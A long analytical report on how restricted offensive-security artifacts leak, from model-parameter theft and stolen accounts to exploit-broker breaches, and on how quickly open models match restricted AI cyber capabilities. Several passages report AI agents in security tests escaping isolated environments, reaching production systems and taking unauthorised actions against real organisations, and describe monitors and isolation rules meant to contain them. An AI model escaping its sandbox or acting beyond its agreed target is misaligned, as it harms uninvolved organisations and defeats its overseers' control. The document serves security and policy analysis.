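ESET had already described the program as probably a proof of concept and had seen no attack that used it, so the main harm was a false alarm. But the leak was real, because VirusTotal's paying customers could download a file that the team had not published. Those customers are mostly defenders, which probably limited the damage. The researchers leaked the file by accident when they used an ordinary security tool without allowing for what it does with uploads, not because anyone hacked or betrayed them. A university that shares an attack agent should forbid recipients to upload it to such services and put a label and a contact address inside the program, so that whoever finds it knows whom to contact.

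### Theft of a model's parameters

The most serious leak would be the theft of a restricted security model's parameters, such as those of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5-Cyber. No such theft appears to have been publicly reported.

Anthropic lists ten measures against theft, including approval by two people before anyone gets access to the parameters and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The parameter files are very large, so copying them out under this limit would be slow and give the company time to notice. Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminals, political hackers and corporate spies. It does not expect them to stop sophisticated insiders or states using new zero-days, and it believes no leading developer could stop such attackers.

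The same security blog, drawing on Anthropic's analysis, also notes that stealing a model's parameters becomes relatively more attractive each time a company closes a legitimate or half-legitimate route to the model, for example with stricter identity checks or better defences against distillation. The checks can still be right, but a company that tightens them should expect to spend more on protecting the parameters too.

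In October 2026, outside researchers used an AI agent to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). They saw some sales, personnel and IT data, but no source code or model parameters. Anthropic said it had detected part of the activity before the researchers reported it, and it shut off the access the same day, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026). The business systems were weaker than one would hope, but nothing suggests that the researchers came close to reaching the model. This was the second time in a year that outsiders had got in through another company's product or staff.

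### Stolen accounts

An attacker who cannot pass vetting can use the account of someone who has. Criminals have done this with ordinary AI services since at least 2024, when the security company Sysdig reported that people were selling access to models through stolen cloud credentials. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of collecting its customers' keys and selling access to its AI services, together with ways to get around the safeguards.

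Attackers now use stolen API keys for intrusions as well. Anthropic (2026) describes one such attacker in a September threat report covering cases from December 2025 to August 2026. All the cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. It has also seen intruders use a customer's stolen account against that customer, and it caught several of these intruders only by comparing many requests over time.

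Thieves also steal session tokens, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in. A stolen token may let someone use an account without the password or physical security key, because the owner has already supplied both. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have such a key, which protects them well against fake sign-in pages but less well against malware that steals tokens from their computers. Its rule that GPT-6 Cyber users connect from approved network addresses helps more against this theft, since a thief would usually connect from somewhere else.

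There is no public evidence that anyone has sold an account from a restricted tier, such as Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access. The nearest case is the key that gave contractors access to Mythos Preview, and nobody has reported that the contractors sold it. But nobody seems to have published a reliable measure of the wider trade in late 2026. A seller with a genuine Red account would also have good reason to avoid public markets, because an advertisement could prompt OpenAI to find and close the account.

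### When an approved user's agent attacks someone

An artifact can also do harm when everyone who holds it has permission. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 and other models with their security safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took unauthorised actions against real targets on the internet. Testers who need both conditions should therefore have to show that they can detect and stop a run that goes beyond its agreed target.

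The same month, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Access terms should therefore require recipients to test how well they isolate an agent, since one built to break into systems may also be able to escape its test environment.

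OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment, which had been left open by mistake, and got into the systems of three organisations. Both companies later paused some of their AI training (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to accept new conditions, set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, testers must run the model without internet access and check the isolation before every evaluation. They should also state in each prompt what is off limits, and have a monitor that ends the run and alerts a person if the model goes too far. The company is preparing similar terms for partners who use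 Mythos 5.

The Toronto worm would escape even more easily under conditions like these. Researchers who pass the university's vetting may run the worm on their own machines, and a well-meaning researcher with a badly isolated laboratory could release it by accident without sharing the code with anyone. It could then reach the computers of people who had no part in the agreement. A contract that only forbids the recipient to share the code does not cover accidental release.

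### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that each of *n* holders has the same probability *p* of leaking an artifact in a given year, and that one holder's leak has no bearing on another's. The chance that none of them leaks is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39% with 50 holders and about 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The chances would be about 5% and 18% if *p* were 0.1%, and about 92% and very nearly 100% if it were 5%.

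Holders also differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose a programme has 50 holders, each with a 1% chance of leaking, and admits ten careless ones, each with a 10% chance. Its overall risk rises from 39% to about 79%, almost as much as if it had admitted 150 more average holders. A programme can therefore grow considerably without much extra danger if it keeps out the applicants with the worst security. This supports the security requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic impose.

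The other doubtful assumption is that holders leak independently. Holders often rely on the same suppliers and software, so one flaw can expose many of them together. In the extreme case, all 200 holders use one platform, which has a 1% chance of failing and is the only way the artifact could leak. The chance of any leak is then 1%, instead of the 87% it would be if each holder had a separate 1% risk, but a failure would expose all 200 at once. Anthropic's experience suggests that shared causes are common. A single setting removed the biological filters for 50,000 people. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company searched about 481 million transcripts for tests in which its models had reached the open internet. It found four, all in environments built by one partner.

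The formula also treats all leaks as equally bad. The first leak of a downloaded copy may be the only one that matters, because nobody can undo it. For hosted access, the harm also depends on how long a leak goes unnoticed. Fifty holders, each with a 1% chance of a leak per year, would produce one leak every two years on average. If each lasted two weeks, as the Mythos one did, outsiders would have access for about seven days a year. Halving the time to discovery would reduce that access as much as halving the number of leaks.

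Glasswing gives only a rough idea of the true leak rate. About 50 organisations have had access since April 2026 and about 150 more since June. If all of them stayed in, that adds up to a little over 100 organisation-years by early December. Nobody has publicly traced a leak to any of these organisations, as distinct from Anthropic's own vendors. At the usual 95% confidence level, a record of no leaks over that period is compatible with any leak rate from zero to nearly 3% per organisation per year.

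That range is right only if someone discovers and reports every leak, which is unlikely. The people who got into Mythos Preview showed it to a journalist, and whoever took LLaMA posted it publicly, but a foreign intelligence service that had copied a model would keep quiet. Holders can also miss incidents when they search their own records. Anthropic's first review of test transcripts found only three of the four incidents. Outsiders can rarely check such searches. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained to Anthropic that nobody else could test its assurances about those incidents while it withheld the logs. If only half of all leaks are discovered and reported, the upper end of the range for Glasswing's partners rises to about 5.5% a year. At that rate, a group of 50 would have a 94% chance of at least one leak within a year.

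## Leaks from exploit brokers and sellers of hacking tools

The AI programmes are too new to have much of a record of leaks. Sellers of exploits and hacking tools have been choosing customers and guarding code for about two decades, and hackers, journalists and courts have exposed several of their failures in detail. Most of these sellers give customers copies of their products, so their experience applies better to research code such as the Toronto worm than to hosted models.

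### How the trade works

Independent researchers and small specialist companies find many of the zero-days that reach the market. They can report a flaw to the software's maker, sometimes for a reward, or sell an exploit for it. Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mainly to intelligence agencies, police forces and the companies that make spyware for them. In September 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero publicly offered up to $20 million for exploits that could take over an iPhone or an Android phone, and said the end user would be a country outside NATO.

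Other companies find flaws themselves and sell directly to governments. One of them, Trenchant, is part of the American defence contractor L3Harris and sells only to the US government and its allies, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

Sellers screen customers mostly by type of organisation and country. Governments add a second check through export licences. Since 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries, has listed some intrusion software among the goods whose export its members should control. Neither check reveals much about how a customer will use an exploit.

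Buyers also want exclusivity. Each additional user makes it more likely that a victim or a security company will notice the exploit, which lets the software's maker fix the flaw. Contracts therefore often spread the payment over time. When Operation Zero bought tools stolen from Trenchant, it paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked and promised more if it kept working. In one case it also agreed to pay $10,000 a month for at least three months of support. These terms give a seller good reason not to report the flaw or sell it widely, but they don't stop the buyer from reselling it.

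### Break-ins at Hacking Team, the NSA and FireEye

In July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of emails, source code and exploits from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The files included working exploits for Adobe Flash, which was then on most personal computers. Criminals added one of them to their attack kits within about two days, just before Adobe released a fix.

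The emails also showed that the company had paid a Russian researcher $45,000 for a Flash exploit without exclusive rights, so he was free to sell it to others. The company had said publicly that it reviewed potential customers for human rights risks. Outsiders could judge this screening only because of the stolen records, which included invoices for sales to Sudan's intelligence service.

A year later, an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Its April 2017 release included EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files across a network. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly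 a third of the hospital and health trusts in England's National Health Service. In June another worm, NotPetya, used EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

The leak accounts for only part of NotPetya's $10 billion in damage. NotPetya's makers first got into companies through a hacked update to Ukrainian accounting software, and the worm could also spread with stolen passwords. It would have done serious damage without the NSA's exploits, though probably less. WannaCry depended much more on EternalBlue.

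Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools, and they may not have been the first outsiders to have some of them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools by March 2016, five months before the first Shadow Brokers release. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from traffic it captured during an NSA attack. If so, better security at the NSA's own offices would not have prevented the leak, because the agency exposed those tools by using them.

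The theft from FireEye, an American security company, had a milder outcome. In December 2020 FireEye announced that state hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. None of the tools contained a zero-day. The company immediately published more than 300 rules that defenders could use to detect the tools, and a list of the known flaws to fix first. No major attack has been publicly traced to the stolen tools.

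The detection rules matched recognisable features of the tools. An AI agent that devises a separate attack for each machine has fewer such features, although its holder could still describe its files and network traffic. A university that shares such an agent could write detection rules in advance and publish them as soon as it learned of a leak.

### The executive who sold Trenchant's exploits

Peter Williams, who had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, stole from Trenchant for about three years and became its general manager during that time. In February 2026 a US judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison for selling a Russian broker eight exploit components meant only for the US government and selected allies, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US Treasury identified the broker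 as Operation Zero.

Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. Williams used his legitimate access to copy the code to a portable hard drive and move it to his own computer. He removed anything from the code that pointed to him or the company, then sent it to the buyer under a false name. An ordinary watermark might not have survived this. Labels and watermarks work better against careless recipients than against a thief who understands the code.

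Williams made his first sale in 2022. Trenchant learned from the FBI only in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components. The company then put Williams in charge of overseeing the internal inquiry, which concluded that the secure network had not been compromised, except that a former employee had improperly connected a device to the internet. Trenchant also fired one of Williams's subordinates, who denied stealing anything. Williams signed his last contract in June 2025, days before a meeting with the FBI about the theft.

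An AI laboratory could avoid part of this failure by deciding beforehand who will investigate a leak. The investigator should be someone who had no access to the leaked material, and senior staff should not be able to steer the inquiry. Requiring two people to approve copying would also have made the theft harder, since Williams would have needed an accomplice or a convincing excuse.

The contracts promised Williams more than $4 million, and he received at least $1.3 million. Zero Day reports that, according to prosecutors, he also earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same period. The court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company, in addition to the $1.3 million he had already agreed to give up. Operation Zero sold the tools on to at least one unauthorised user, according to a Treasury statement quoted by MeriTalk. Williams kept selling even after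 he discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians.

Williams's lawyer argued that he had chosen the tools least likely to cause harm and that nobody had shown he knew the buyer would resell them to a government. But the buyer, Operation Zero, openly advertises the Russian government as a customer. After the sale, Williams's judgment about which tools were less harmful had no effect on how Operation Zero's customers used them.

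### Phone exploits that reached criminals

In March 2026, Google's security researchers described an iPhone exploit kit that its developers called Coruna. The kit combined 23 exploits into five complete ways of taking over a phone. According to Help Net Security's *Coruna*, it passed from a commercial surveillance operation to state-linked spies and finally to financially motivated criminals.

Particle.news' *Google Details 'Coruna' iPhone Exploit Kit as Leaked State‑Grade Tools Spread* reports that a surveillance company's customer was using the Coruna kit in February 2025, suspected Russian spies put it on Ukrainian websites in July, and criminals had it on Chinese-language gambling and cryptocurrency sites by December. These dates are when researchers saw each group use the kit, so each may have had it earlier. iVerify, a mobile security company, estimated that attackers had compromised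 roughly 42,000 devices.

Coruna worked on versions of the iPhone's software up to 17.2.1, which Apple had replaced by early 2024. By the time the criminals had the kit, it no longer worked on up-to-date phones, but so many people had not updated that it was still worth using. An exploit can remain valuable to a thief, who will rob anyone vulnerable, after it has lost much of its value to a spy, who wants to reach a particular careful person.

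Nobody has publicly shown how Coruna changed hands. The Hacker News (2026) infers an active market for second-hand exploits, and iVerify saw similarities between Coruna and earlier tools by developers connected to the US government. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) quotes a press report that Trenchant built Coruna. The timing would fit, since Williams was selling to Operation Zero from 2022 to 2025, but the public court records don't identify the tools he sold, so the connection is plausible but unproven. Two weeks after its report on Coruna, Google described DarkSword, another set of iPhone exploits that several attackers had adopted.

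### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is probably the closest commercial parallel to a restricted attack agent. Penetration testers use it to imitate an intruder, particularly to control machines they have already broken into. It has been on sale since 2012, and its owner, Fortra, had already taken steps to control who could get it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%*.

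Criminals got Cobalt Strike despite the vetting of buyers, mostly by downloading pirated copies from illegal marketplaces, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Older versions were especially popular, and state hackers used cracked copies too. Some criminals preferred a genuine licence. Chat logs from the Conti ransomware gang, leaked in 2022, show it budgeting about $60,000 to buy one secretly through a legitimate company. To prevent this, the vetting would have had to detect that a real business was buying for someone else. Anthropic's and OpenAI's checks on organisations face the same difficulty.

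Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (April 2023) announced a campaign with Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share information about threats. A US court, partly on copyright grounds, allowed the partners to disrupt servers running cracked copies of Fortra's hacking tool Cobalt Strike. In June 2024, police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency joined the campaign and took down 593 internet addresses linked to unauthorised copies.

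Fortra reported in March 2025 that unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike had fallen by 80% in two years. The figure is based on copies "observed in the wild", as TechTarget's *Cobalt Strike abuse drops 80% following takedown campaign* makes clear, although some headlines described it as a fall in malicious use. Such counts usually come from searching the internet for servers that respond as Cobalt Strike does, so criminals who hid their servers better or switched to another tool would disappear from the count. Alternatives included Sliver, which is free, and Brute Ratel, a commercial tool whose cracked copies had circulated since 2022. Fortra also has an interest in reporting good news about its own product.

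Even so, hiding can hardly explain all of a fall as large as 80%. The campaign very probably made Cobalt Strike less convenient for criminals. Showing that they attacked fewer organisations would require separate evidence about attacks.

The campaign also began 11 years after the tool went on sale and needed a court order, several companies and police in many countries. It succeeded partly because an intruder using Cobalt Strike has to run a server that the captured machines can reach. An AI agent that calls a hosted model also depends on a server that can be shut down. The Toronto worm may leave no central server for a court to shut down, because it can run its model on captured machines.

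### Advance warnings to Microsoft's partners

Since 2008, Microsoft has used the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to tell vetted security companies about flaws in its products, typically two weeks before it publishes the fixes, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*. Partners sign a non-disclosure agreement in return for technical details, and some have also received proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an attack works. Partners use this information to prepare protections that they can switch on when the fix appears, because many customers take weeks to install it.

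In July 2025, attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 servers at organisations around the world. Microsoft blamed groups linked to China and investigated whether a partner had leaked its security alerts, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The Chinese government denied involvement.

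The case for a leak rests mainly on timing. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reports that the first attacks came on 7 July, only hours after some partners had received details. This evidence is weakened by the alerts Microsoft had also sent on 24 June and 3 July, according to Particle.news, because an attack on any day in that fortnight would have come no more than nine days after an alert. Another possible source was a researcher's demonstration of the main flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, which meant attackers had known for weeks that SharePoint was worth examining. A leak is quite likely, but nobody has publicly proved one.

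Microsoft changed the programme in August without waiting for proof. Companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, now get a general written description instead of the code (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). The rule makes sense whatever the SharePoint inquiry finds, because a Chinese company that receives details of an unfixed flaw may have to break either its contract with Microsoft or Chinese law, and checking the company's honesty can't resolve that conflict.

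FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from an American think tank, describes two earlier incidents of this kind. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese security company, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement after exploit code for a Windows flaw appeared online. In 2021 Microsoft investigated whether partners had leaked details of flaws in its Exchange email software that attackers exploited widely just before it released the fix.

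The new limit may protect less than it would have a few years ago. Without the code, the recipient has to write an exploit from the description, and AI systems like the one Ullah and colleagues built have made that much cheaper. Microsoft could also delay the description until the fix is out, but then the partner would have no time to prepare protection for its customers.

### The early leak of the PHP flaws

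In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites, tried to keep two critical flaws secret until everyone had a fix. The more serious one could let an attacker run code on some servers without logging in. A researcher at the security firm Calif reported it on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

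Most people get PHP from a distributor that packages it, so the maintainers could not simply publish a fix. They gave distributors the corrected code in advance under an embargo, an agreement not to release or discuss it before a set time. They also briefed companies that filter web traffic. A board member of the foundation, quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), said close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo.

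The flaws stayed secret for about ten weeks, then leaked in at least three ways. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, their catalogue numbers began to circulate on an online forum. The user who posted them apologised later and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, which continued to circulate after the company deleted it. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day, but Chainguard, which distributes secure versions of open-source software, then published fixed copies more than six hours before the new time.

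Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other vendors had confirmed exploits in the wild, and that the usual rules allow an early release when that happens. The foundation's board member replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the fix. That is consistent with both accounts, since the attempt may have failed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release.

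Chainguard made its fixed copies available to everyone, but most PHP users rely on other distributors and had no fix from them to install during those six hours. Meanwhile, an attacker could compare Chainguard's copy with the old version and see what had changed. Volker Dusch, who coordinated much of the work for the foundation, said that people can now turn such a fix into an exploit much faster than before (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*).

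Lorenc's account suggests that an attacker might need very little information to find an embargoed flaw. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP. That night, Lorenc said, the company found the flaw with its own tools and a leading AI model, using a basic prompt. Chainguard is skilled and may have had other clues, but its experience suggests that an embargo now has to keep the affected program's name secret, as well as the technical details. That is hard when about 100 companies need to schedule staff for the release.

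### How far the parallel holds

A team that gives attack code to vetted laboratories faces most of the risks that Trenchant and Fortra faced. The code is small and easy to copy, each laboratory has its own staff and contractors, and a recipient can pass the code to people the team does not know. University laboratories also usually have weaker security than a company that keeps its products on an air-gapped network.

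Leaked AI artifacts differ from exploits in what the holder, or anybody else, can do afterwards.

| Artifact | What a leak gives an outsider | What can limit the harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploit | A way to use one flaw | A fix, on machines whose owners install it |
| Attack tool such as Cobalt Strike | A general tool with recognisable features | Detection rules and action against its servers |
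| AI agent with an open-weight model | A program that can devise new attacks | Better-secured targets, since no single fix works against it |
| Hosted AI model | Use of the model until someone notices | Closing the account, which does not recall exploits already written |

The developer of a hosted model can revoke access after a leak, which removes the worst feature of the older cases. Anthropic could cut off the contractors who reached Mythos Preview, whereas the NSA could only warn Microsoft about EternalBlue. But an outsider who had already written exploits with a hosted model could still sell them on the ordinary exploit market.

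An exploit seller loses money when its product leaks, so it has a strong commercial reason to guard it. A researcher who receives an agent for free loses much less if it leaks, but is probably also less tempted to sell it. Williams stood to receive $2 million for a single tool under one contract, while an agent that a competent team could rebuild from open-weight parts would presumably sell for far less. However, a collection of zero-days written by an AI model would be worth about as much as any other collection of zero-days, so its holder should expect similar attempts to steal it.

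### What the record cannot show

The public record is biased towards failures. People hear about a leak when somebody publishes the stolen files, uses them widely or goes to court. A broker that has kept hundreds of exploits secret for years has no reason to announce it, and nobody knows how many such brokers or exploits there are. Leaks can also stay hidden, as they did at Trenchant for more than two years. The known cases therefore show how leaks happen and how bad they can be, but not how often they happen.

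MAPP comes closest to having a usable total for calculating a leak rate, because Microsoft releases fixes every month. From late 2008 to August 2025 it went through roughly 200 monthly rounds, with three publicly known incidents in 2012, 2021 and 2025, or about 1.5% of rounds. Only the 2012 incident involved a confirmed breach of the agreement. The true rate could be lower if the other two suspicions were wrong, or much higher if some partners secretly leaked details to spies who used them sparingly.

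The cases also don't show how much harm secrecy prevented before a leak. The NSA used its Windows exploits for years before the Shadow Brokers published them. Secrecy kept criminals from using those exploits during that time, but it also left Microsoft unable to fix the flaws. The leak doesn't show how long others would have taken to find the flaws independently.

Microsoft could measure part of the leak rate by occasionally sending each partner details of a different invented flaw and monitoring servers for attempts to use it. An attempt would point to a particular partner, which the timing of the SharePoint attacks could not do. The method would waste some of the partners' effort, and it would miss a spy who first tested the flaw privately and found it was fake. Anthropic and OpenAI could adapt the method by giving each partner organisation a few account keys that should never be used,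 and counting how many appear in requests.

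## How quickly others have rebuilt restricted AI capabilities

Even if an artifact never leaks, restricting it works only until somebody else builds one that is good enough. The oldest well-documented case is GPT-2, which OpenAI described in February 2019. OpenAI kept the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, private until November. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had not released its training text, so they collected web pages much as OpenAI had.

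Others had made partial progress sooner. By May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover, a model the same size as GPT-2 that wrote convincing fake news. In June a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, announced that he had trained a full-sized copy of GPT-2. He decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI and others, and it turned out to be much weaker than the original.

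The word "replication" is often used for three different things. Repeating a published result means confirming the finding, such as that a bigger model trained on web text writes more coherently. Matching a capability means building something that does the same job by any method, as Grover's makers did. Rebuilding the model means following the original method closely enough to get nearly the same model, which Gokaslan and Cohen attempted. An attacker only needs the capability, so the date of the first capability match is the one that matters for security. For GPT-2, that was about three months after the announcement if Grover counts as a match, and about six if it doesn't.

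### Whether small models already matched Mythos Preview

If open-weight models could already do what Claude Mythos Preview did, Anthropic's restriction did not delay others from gaining the same capabilities. Fort argued something close to this within two days of the announcement. He took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, including a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both operating systems. For each flaw, he gave a range of models only the function that contained it, explained how that function fitted into the system, and asked them to assess it in a single request. Some of his prompts included hints about what to consider.

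All eight models tested spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including an open-weight one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Results varied widely on the OpenBSD flaw, which is subtler. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem and proposed essentially the fix that OpenBSD had adopted, while Qwen3 32B, also open-weight, said the code was robust.

A reader then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this test with more models, three times each. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called the repaired code vulnerable every time. They gave the same answer whether or not the flaw was there, so their success on the original code is poor evidence that they understood it. GPT-OSS-120b was right about both versions in every run.

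The other replication used stronger models. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two closed models that anyone could buy access to, inside a free coding agent. It gave the agent the file that contained the flaw. The model first planned how to divide the file into chunks, 42 in the case of the FreeBSD file. A separate agent then examined each chunk and could look at other files to check a suspicion.

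Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts, and also a flaw in how Botan, a cryptography library, checks certificates. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw, again in all three attempts. In FFmpeg and wolfSSL, both models looked in roughly the right area but didn't identify the flaw. Each file cost less than $30 to scan. Vidoc did not try to build exploits or test any open-weight models.

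In both studies, someone who already knew about the flaw had chosen where to look. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much this helps. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, tested five models on the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws, giving them either the whole file or only the relevant function, with eight attempts each. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts with the whole file, but identified at least two of the flaw's three components in every attempt with the function. GPT-5.4 made the FreeBSD flaw its main finding in two of eight attempts with the whole file and in all eight with the function.

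Vidoc did much better than Semgrep on whole files, probably because its agents read them in small pieces. This supports Fort's view that the system around the model matters a great deal. But a file is a tiny part of an operating system. The core of FreeBSD has about 35,000 files, so a scanner that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would produce about 350 false alarms, which somebody would have to separate from the real flaws.

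In *System Over Model*, Fort took on this harder problem. His company built a simple scanner in which a cheap model writes a short briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings in several rounds. The team ran it over the whole FreeBSD core with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of possible flaws remained after the reviews. The team examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones and found several real, previously unreported bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. All the team's experiments together cost less than $100.

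That is a good answer to much of Semgrep's objection, since nobody told the scanner where those bugs were, but it is a less complete answer about Mythos Preview. The scanner reliably caught only a handful of the 15 flaws that Fort's company had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort also tested the FreeBSD flaw by scanning the file that contains it, and noticing a flaw there is easier than ranking it among the top 40 of several hundred candidates. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside tester, clearbluejar, ran the scanner over about 50 files with two open-weight models, and both at first appeared to miss the FreeBSD flaw.

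Cheap models were already useful for finding flaws in April, so restricting Mythos Preview probably did little to keep that ability from attackers. But none of these tests produced a working exploit. Fort asked his models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got some plausible plans, but he didn't run any of them. Headlines such as The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* therefore overstated the evidence.

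### How far ahead it was

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was two or three months ahead.

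This seems to contradict a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was comparable to Mythos. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) reported the finding in May. Epoch AI explains most of the disagreement. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger version. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models, because both scored near the maximum.

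Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, records of serious flaws in the software of 21 notable organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic was giving partners free usage at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same amount of usage. In curl, a program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

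A hosted rival was available almost at once, though it was weaker at the ability that had worried Anthropic most. By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed an AISI test in which an agent must take over a simulated company network. AISI and its American counterpart ran such models with their safeguards off, so an attacker with an ordinary account would have had to get around those safeguards to do as well. Restricting Mythos Preview denied unapproved users its advantage over the best hosted model they could misuse, and that advantage shrank within a few months.

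### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An open-weight substitute matters more because no company can monitor its use or close a user's account. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was AISI's first public measurement of how long such substitutes take to appear. AISI tested an open-weight model, looked for older closed models that had done about equally well, and counted the months between their releases.

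The evaluation used 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or taking a compiled program apart. A technical person without security training could usually solve 18 of them, while 8 need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

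AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines and no defenders. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for security work. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning as well as from a lack of hacking skill.

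The open-weight models were cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker who needs many attempts may therefore prefer the weaker model. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true capability gap may be slightly smaller than it measured.

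The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched were all ones the public could already pay to use. The gap of four to seven months therefore measures how far open-weight developers trail closed ones in general, and provides little evidence of how much delay vetting adds. AISI also warned that its results could not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

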